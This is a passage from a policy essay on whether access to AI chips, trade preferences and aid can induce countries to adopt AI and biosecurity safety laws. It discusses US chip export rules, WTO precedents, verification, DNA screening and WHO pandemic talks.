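Access to AI chips is a good reward for countries that require companies to test their models, because companies that pass the tests can use the chips as they wish. It is a much weaker reward for countries that ban large training runs, because the ban rules out one of the main uses of the chips, although a country could still run existing models on them. The 2025 draft instead depends mostly on governments sharing a fear of superintelligence, and on threats against those that don't.

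The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a different gap because its halt orders apply only to companies in member countries. To reach outsiders, members would have to add a penalty such as denying them chips.

All these plans become less effective if developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips. Governments could then miss dangerous models if they raised the computing threshold to spare ordinary companies, but lowering it would cover far more companies and make the rules harder to enforce.

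### Import bans and the shrimp-turtle ruling

World trade law generally forbids import bans and discrimination between WTO members, so a ban on AI products from uncertified countries would need an exception. The closest precedent is a 1989 US law that barred shrimp imports from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. To be certified, most countries had to require shrimp boats to use a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

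In October 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the law served conservation, one of the purposes allowed by Article XX. The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, and had turned away shrimp caught with the right device if they came from an uncertified country. It had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained, and it gave countries it refused to certify no hearing or written reasons.

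The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. It began to accept other countries' programmes if they protected turtles as well as its own, allowed in shrimp from uncertified countries if the boats had used turtle excluder devices, and sought a turtle protection agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the United States again and lost in 2001.

A government can therefore make imports depend on another country's laws, which is the central feature of jurisdictional certification. An AI scheme would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it judged foreign laws by their effect, gave reasons for refusals, and offered every country a real chance to negotiate. Individual exporters are harder to deal with, because if a careful company in an uncertified country can still export, its government feels less pressure to pass the law. The importing government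 could argue that a company's AI safety practices, unlike a fishing net, are almost impossible to check from abroad without the local regulator's help.

The WTO's conservation exception hardly fits AI, because it covers natural resources that can run out. The exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health is closer, but WTO judges ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. A country facing a ban on its goods could cite the European Union's AI Act as a less restrictive measure, because it applies to foreign companies' models sold in the Union without requiring their governments to pass AI laws. The importing government would reply that a model can help someone make a pathogen even if it is never exported, but it would still need to explain how refusing the country's other goods reduced that danger.

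The ban could survive a WTO challenge even if experts disagree about AI risk. When the WTO's appeal judges upheld France's ban on asbestos in 2001, they said a government could choose its own level of protection and rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But France had decades of evidence that asbestos causes cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence on the chance that an AI system will cause a global catastrophe.

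Article XXI, on essential security, gives governments more freedom, though less than they often claim. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, but ruled that panels could review whether an emergency in international relations existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States does not accept that panels may review such claims. Refusing chips to a military rival would probably be easier to defend under Article XXI than refusing goods from a friendly country because it lacks an AI law.

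Much AI reaches foreign customers as an online service, and a separate WTO agreement covers services. That agreement has exceptions for health and security but none for conservation. How far a country must open its market depends on which services it has promised to open.

A ban might continue even after a legal defeat. The WTO has had no working appeal court since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing. The country facing the ban might then retaliate without waiting for WTO permission. Members of an AI treaty could avoid disputes among themselves by agreeing to the trade rules in advance, but non-members would keep their WTO rights. Nobody brought a trade case against the Montreal Protocol's ban, which exempted non-members that met its standards.

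### The American chip rule of November 2026

Existing chip controls mostly depend on who the buyer is. The US Commerce Department filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule introduced two licence requirements.

The first requirement applies to chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. The requirement does not cover the systems that shops and social media companies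 use to recommend products or posts.

The second requirement applies to advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the new licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Both operate under Malaysian law, so the exemption does not reward Malaysia for improving its laws.

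The rule does let the United States penalise "countries that tolerate evasion" by restricting imports from them, demanding more licences or downgrading their status in its export control system. This threat is negative conditionality that links trade to how well a country polices chip smuggling. It does not require the country to make AI developers test their models. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary can also add countries to the licence list and has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

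Rivalry with China is clearly the main reason for the rule. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. The rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are also safety concerns, but in connection with foreign armed forces and intelligence services. According to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had overlooked smuggling. The rule appeared as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

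A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register allows some sales of advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to US customers. The buyer must also screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions protect American supply and keep out particular users, but they give the Chinese government no reason to regulate its AI developers.

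An earlier American scheme came closer to rewarding governments, though more for controlling technology than for passing laws on the safety of AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but let a country roughly double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. After protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

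### How the countries on the licence list responded

Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and began talks with the United States (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia asked companies how the rule would affect them. The rule followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had sent more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

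Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for the re-export of American AI chips in July 2025. On 12 November 2026, days before the new rule, it said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). The timing suggests that chip access can push a government to regulate, although Malaysia also has its own reasons to oversee data centres, which use a lot of electricity.

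The outcome was less encouraging for Malaysia, which still ended up on the licence list. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, warned that the American measures would reduce demand for the region's data centres. A government has little reason to go further if it can adopt controls and still be treated like one that did nothing. A published standard for leaving the list would strengthen the incentive and answer the complaint that the United States exempts its own companies while restricting their local competitors.

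### The San Francisco Declaration

In the same week as the chip rule, ten governments announced the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on protecting AI supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Singapore joined the accord while the United States was placing it on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

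The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as an effort to build a coalition to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions trustworthy AI systems, but it begins with prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

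Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the partners consider protecting AI supply chains a shared task. Chinese state media see the declaration as an attempt to shut China out. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of using security to build an "exclusive small circle" and blockade the AI supply chain.

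The accord could start a chip club, since it includes several important suppliers and buyers. Its members would first have to agree on what a national AI safety law should contain and how a country outside the group could qualify. If China could never qualify, the club would give it no reason to pass such a law.

### Whether refusing chips creates rival suppliers

A country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make its own. China is building a domestic AI chip industry (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If China succeeds, it can supply itself and sell to other governments that don't want to meet American conditions.

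A rival supplier can weaken a condition even if its chips are worse than American ones. As with aid from a rival lender, a government will turn down the American offer if it would be better off with weaker chips and no conditions than with the best chips and a required safety law.

Supporters of controls can reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls on AI chips. In 2025 it also discouraged its companies from buying some chips the United States was willing to sell. Controls on chipmaking equipment may slow the Chinese industry even as controls on chips increase demand for its products. The net effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls.

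A conditional offer should also provoke less of this investment than a permanent refusal, since a country that can obtain chips by passing a law has less need to build its own factories. This is a good argument for the Secure Chips Agreement over the present American rules, but only if the offer is reliable. Chip factories take years to plan and build, and American policy on AI chips changed several times between January 2025 and November 2026, so a cautious government might pass the law and still invest in its own chips.

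### Who controls the suppliers

Because there are few chip suppliers, it is possible to withhold chips from countries that don't meet a safety standard, but this also gives the suppliers' governments great power over other countries. These governments could use the safety condition to win unrelated concessions, or ignore the standard themselves while enforcing it abroad. The United States would be very unlikely to refuse chips to its own companies because a foreign body had withdrawn the country's certification, and countries without a chip industry would have no similar way to punish it.

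Trager and colleagues partly address this problem by leaving certification to an organisation whose board includes countries without frontier AI. Suppliers would also have less discretion if they accepted the duties placed on the United States after the shrimp case, such as recognising equally effective foreign rules. But a certificate only removes one reason for refusing chips. To protect a certified country fully, suppliers would have to promise to sell to it, and the United States would be reluctant to give up the freedom to refuse on security grounds.

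Several countries share control of the AI chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. These countries could in principle restrain the United States, but shared control has so far extended American power more than it has limited it. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure.

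Import bans would give power to more countries than chip denial would. The European Union and India make few advanced AI chips, but American AI companies want to sell to customers there. If both could refuse AI products from uncertified countries, the United States would have a commercial reason to keep its laws up to standard. Trager and colleagues' original design therefore gives countries that buy AI leverage that the Secure Chips Agreement lacks, although to use it they would have to be willing to go without American AI.

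Building monitoring into the chips could add to buyers' distrust. Belfield suggests features such as location tracking, which would help inspectors find smuggled chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could contain such tracking or a means of shutting them down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. Buyers would have more reason to accept tracking if independent engineers could inspect the design and confirm that the supplier could not disable the chips.

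## Whether the case for linkage holds for existential risks

The chip proposals are one version of an argument that could apply to any existential risk, that a benefit such as trade, technology or aid can persuade other governments to pass and apply safety laws. The argument has six premises:

1. The danger depends on the laws of many countries.
2. The governments that hold the benefit want those laws and would withdraw the benefit from a country without them.
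3. The target country values the benefit more than the activity the law would restrict.
4. Other governments can see a breach before it does its harm.
5. Officials in the target country apply the law once it exists.
6. The pressure does not move the activity somewhere more dangerous.

### Which countries' laws matter

Scott Barrett, who built the first formal model of trade sanctions in environmental treaties, later sorted global public goods by how many countries must act to supply them. Anomaly (2009) describes three of these types in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. The book also has a chapter on mutual restraint, or agreeing on what states should not do.

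| Type | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country |
| Aggregate effort | Protecting the ozone layer | Most large polluters |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Every country |
| Mutual restraint | Ending nuclear tests | Every country able to test |

Linkage is of little use against an asteroid, because a country able to deflect one would want to do so to protect itself. Anomaly notes, however, that each capable country may wait for another to pay. Some AI safety work is similar, because one country can discover how to make a model safer and publish the method for everyone.

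DNA screening is closer to a weakest-link problem, because unregulated companies create safe havens. But only countries with companies that sell DNA, or machines for making it, can become safe havens, so a screening law anywhere else would be mostly compliance on paper.

Laboratory safety is an aggregate effort, so a scheme that covered only some laboratories would still help. Suppose 50 laboratories each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5%. If ten of them cut their own chance to one in 10,000, the total falls to about 4%, even if the other forty change nothing.

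Limits on the most dangerous AI systems are a case of mutual restraint. They now depend on the few countries with leading developers or very large data centres. A law in a country with neither would add little safety, though it could matter later if dangerous models become cheaper to build.

### Whether governments would withdraw the benefit

The countries with the most trade and aid to withhold are not eager to enforce AI rules. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Either government might still want other countries to accept limits, but it would find them harder to persuade if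 it refused the same limits itself.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may come only after a crisis. Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They recommend drafting agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. This is sensible preparation for a limited disaster, but the worst AI accident might leave no one alive to adopt the agreements.

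The obstacle to linkage on DNA screening is that the likely enforcers have been slow to pass screening laws themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American screening framework within 90 days. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that the deadline passed without new guidance. Two senators introduced a bill for mandatory screening in January 2026, and AIP's policy tracker page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action on it. In June 2026, researchers and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part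 of a wider biotechnology law.

A government cannot credibly threaten to withdraw a tariff cut because another country lacks a law that it lacks itself. WTO judges would probably also see such a penalty as arbitrary discrimination. Once the United States or the European Union has a screening law, its DNA makers will have a commercial reason to demand that foreign competitors face the same rules, which should make the threat more believable.

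### What the target would have to give up

Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade sanctions and contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, which had none and covered only 38 wealthy countries. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete. CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes, while cleaner energy was expensive at the time and threatened powerful companies. A trade penalty large enough to get countries to phase out CFCs might therefore have failed to get them to switch to cleaner energy.

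Rules on existential risks also differ in how much they restrict. Screening DNA orders lets manufacturers sell nearly everything they sold before, and licensing laboratories lets most research continue. A ban on large AI training runs, by contrast, prohibits the activity itself. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the winner of the AI race as gaining a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and a government that believes this will not give up that advantage for lower steel tariffs.

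Convincing a government that a danger is more serious can reduce the reward it needs to comply. In the first example, a country needed a tariff cut worth more than $9 million a year to make a $10 million screening law worthwhile. If its ministers decided the law was worth $5 million to their own people instead of $1 million, a cut worth just over $5 million would be enough. Evidence about the risk may be cheaper than trade concessions, and it also gives officials a reason to apply the law properly.

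### Breaches that stay hidden

The earlier example of linked agreements assumed that partners notice a breach within a year. It set *d*, the weight a government gives to the next year, at 0.6. A government that broke both the trade agreement and the risk rule would gain 9 and lose 12, so it kept both.

Now suppose the government breaks only the risk rule and hides this for one extra year. It gains 5 in each of the two years, but counts the second year's gain as 3. The punishment is as large as before but starts a year later, so the government counts it as 0.6 × 12 = 7.2.

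| | Partners notice in the first year | Breach stays hidden for one extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the risk rule | 5 | 8 |
| Later loss | 12 | 7.2 |
| Does cheating pay? | No | Yes |

The government can also break the trade agreement in the second year, just before its partners find out. This gains it another 4 × 0.6, or 2.4, without increasing the punishment.

Imperfect inspections can prevent this. A government ends up 7 worse off if inspectors catch it in the first year, and 3.2 better off if they miss it and it times its trade breach well. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a one-in-three chance of catching it in the first year.

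Biological weapons programmes have stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s while secretly expanding a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention has no inspectors, and a trade penalty imposed almost twenty years after a breach would deter few governments.

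The calculation also assumes that somebody is left to impose the penalty, which would not be true after human extinction. A government that takes the danger seriously already has a reason to be careful, and the threat of punishment after a disaster adds nothing to it. Conditions must therefore apply to steps that outsiders can see well before a disaster, such as a law in force, a licence for each laboratory, regular inspections and a public record of enforcement. Other countries should withdraw a benefit when a country turns inspectors away.

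The most visible step in AI development is probably the movement of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could use existing technology to count chips and install cameras. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, especially if a developer spreads one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think governments with strong political will could verify many agreements, but most of the methods in the paper need years of research.

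### Applying the law

Pressure from abroad has often produced good laws but poor enforcement, as with money laundering. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025, would be similarly weak on laboratories. It requires each country to have plans that cover laboratory safety and security, but only "subject to the availability of resources" (WHO, 2025). A poor country with an unsafe laboratory could truthfully say that it had no money for a better one. A donor that wanted the rule to have any effect would have to pay for equipment and inspectors.

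DNA screening should be easier to check. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, provides for audits and for decoy orders at random intervals. A company that failed these checks could lose its certified status and face damages of up to $750,000. Recipients of federal money would have to buy from a compliant supplier, so dishonest companies would also lose customers.

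### Where the activity goes

The American bill would apply to any company that sells synthetic DNA to customers in the United States, wherever the company is based. This could change practice abroad without any foreign government passing a law. But the bill would not cover companies that sell only in their own country or to other markets, and this gap is the best argument for placing conditions on countries as well as companies.

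Buyers may also make DNA themselves instead of ordering it. The Arms Control Association warns that benchtop synthesisers, machines small enough for an ordinary laboratory, could let people secretly produce dangerous pathogens or toxins. The bill covers companies that sell these machines to Americans. A foreign screening law that covered only DNA orders would satisfy a carelessly written trade condition while pushing the riskiest customers towards the machines.

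The United States has gone further with research money. The May 2025 order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and in others whose oversight falls short of American standards. Such research can make pathogens more infectious or deadly. The order therefore makes funding depend on a country's oversight of a potentially catastrophic risk outside AI.

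Cutting off American funding for risky research abroad probably gives the United States little influence. The foreign government loses money only for the research that worries American officials, and it can pay for that research itself. In an earlier case, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received roughly $600,000 of American money through a research charity, did not hand over laboratory records that American officials requested. The United States barred it from federal funding for ten years in 2023. The institute lost a small grant, but the officials still did not get the records. A tariff cut on the country's main exports would be a much larger incentive, but losing it would also hurt people with no connection to the laboratory.

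### Pathogen samples in return for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement includes a linked bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return, companies that make vaccines, tests and medicines would supply the WHO. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices, The Peninsula reports.

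Developing countries had asked for a fixed share of this kind, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). They feared being left without vaccines, as they had been early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Indonesia had the same fear when it stopped sharing bird flu samples.

The bargain is unfinished because governments adopted the main agreement but left the rules of the exchange to an annex. No country can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and received another year. Once the agreement is open for signature, it will enter into force 30 days after 60 countries ratify it, according to WHO.

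Nine rounds of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex between July 2025 and November 2026 ended without a final text. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports significant progress in the latest round, with three more rounds due in January, February and March. Governments again committed to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

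Much of the dispute is about whether the promised benefits will be enforceable. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes standard contracts that more than 80 countries proposed in December 2025, which would impose binding duties from the start on anyone who received a pathogen through the system. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that such rigid terms could slow early research, burden small companies and lead scientists to get pathogens elsewhere.

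Both sides have since offered plans with binding contracts. The African countries want the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, while the European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases and allow more varied forms of access. When talks resumed in September 2026, developing countries united in demanding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Some delegations saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

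Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that pathogens give developing countries reliable leverage. A spreading disease will soon reach a country willing to share samples without conditions, and it may be impractical to prove whose sample a company used. Love proposes enforcing the duty to share vaccines when a company seeks government approval to sell its product.

Governments do control that permission, so Love's plan has a firmer basis. But few would keep an effective vaccine from their own people during a pandemic to punish its maker, so they would need to settle the contracts beforehand. The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, so some companies might have to join without their government's support.

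### Whether shared benefits work better than penalties

Rewards avoid the retaliation and job losses that penalties can cause. Governments that face conditions are also more likely to see the deal as fair if it brings them something new. Inspectors depend on local cooperation, which a country is more likely to give while it benefits from the deal.

Some rewards should not be conditional. If a country breaks a laboratory rule and its partners respond by withholding vaccines, an outbreak there is more likely to spread to other countries. Withholding safety training or support for disease surveillance would also increase the risk. It would make more sense to provide all three unconditionally and attach the conditions to tariff cuts or other benefits that do not directly affect the risk.

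Some writers propose that the countries leading in AI share its economic gains with others, including rivals, in return for restraint. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI systems might help enforce treaties, explains that such deals could reduce the pressure to race. But as with aid, the receiving country may doubt the promise, because the leader could easily break it once its lead is too large to challenge.

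The promise could therefore become unenforceable just as it falls due. Delay also weakens the promise. With *d* at 0.6, a benefit of 10 a year is worth 15 today if it starts next year, but less than 2 if it starts in five years, even if the country is certain to receive it. A leading country that wants restraint now would do better to provide benefits now, such as computing time or a share in its AI companies.

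The article proposes building AI agents that refuse instructions that would violate a treaty, which could make a promise to share benefits nearly irrevocable. This would work only if other countries could check the agents and the leading country could not replace them with ones that would follow such instructions.

### A small exporter with a high-containment laboratory

A hypothetical country exports clothing under a tariff preference and has one laboratory for the deadliest pathogens. Licensing and inspecting the laboratory properly costs $4 million a year and is worth $1 million to the country, so ignoring the rules leaves it $3 million better off. If the tariff cut is worth $12 million, the country gains by complying as long as breaking the rules carries a more than one in four chance of losing the cut. The more expensive screening law in the earlier example needed a chance above three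 in four.

Linkage has a good chance of working here, provided the condition does not penalise countries for reporting laboratory accidents. If a country loses its tariff preference after reporting an accident, its scientists will learn not to report accidents. The condition should require prompt reports and penalise concealment. It should also require a national regulator that can close a laboratory the same day, because withdrawing a tariff preference takes months.

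The country could object that most laboratories of this kind are in Europe and North America, and that rich countries have accidents too. Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak began with a leak from a high-security site at Pirbright. Partners could answer this by opening their own laboratories to the same inspectors. But if the army runs the laboratory and the government thinks it needs a secret weapons programme, a tariff cut on shirts will probably not change its mind.

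### A data-centre host that depends on imported chips

A country that rents out computing power has more to lose from a ban on chips than from most tariffs. Its government could register large data centres, make them identify their customers and give inspectors access. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of regulation. Such a country would probably accept these rules as a condition of getting chips, though it might enforce them without much enthusiasm.

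If the supplier carries out its threat, the host's losses build gradually, because chips already in the country keep running. Suppose a host earns $400 million a year and must replace a quarter of its chips each year. If deliveries stop, it loses $100 million in the first year, $200 million in the second, $300 million in the third and $400 million a year from then on. With *d* at 0.6, the host values this loss at about $326 million, compared with $600 million if all the chips stopped at once. A rival supplier would reduce the loss further.

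The host may also not know what its customers are doing, because a foreign developer can rent computers through several companies and split its work among them. The law would also need to cover the developer's own country, or the host could comply in good faith while someone used its data centres to train a dangerous model.

### A great power with its own developers and chips

Linkage is weakest against a country that leads in AI and can make or buy its own chips. If a great power expected a one-off gain of 30 from breaking an AI rule, its partners would have to impose a loss of 20 a year to deter it. In the earlier example, the trade agreement was worth 6 a year to each government, so ending all trade under it would impose a loss of only that much.

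A great power can also retaliate. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. By November both governments had suspended some of their harshest measures. A threat to cut off trade over an AI law would meet similar resistance, and each government would suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to hold it back.

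The United States and China might still restrain their developers if each believed that the other's AI projects threatened its survival. Each side would then benefit from the other's restraint, which it could lose by cheating. This would be closer to arms control than to trade linkage, and it would depend on inspections that neither government is ready to accept.

Countries that buy AI also have some influence. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could allow only AI agents that meet certain standards into their markets. American and Chinese companies might meet those standards to keep their customers, but they could still train a more dangerous model at home and never sell it abroad.
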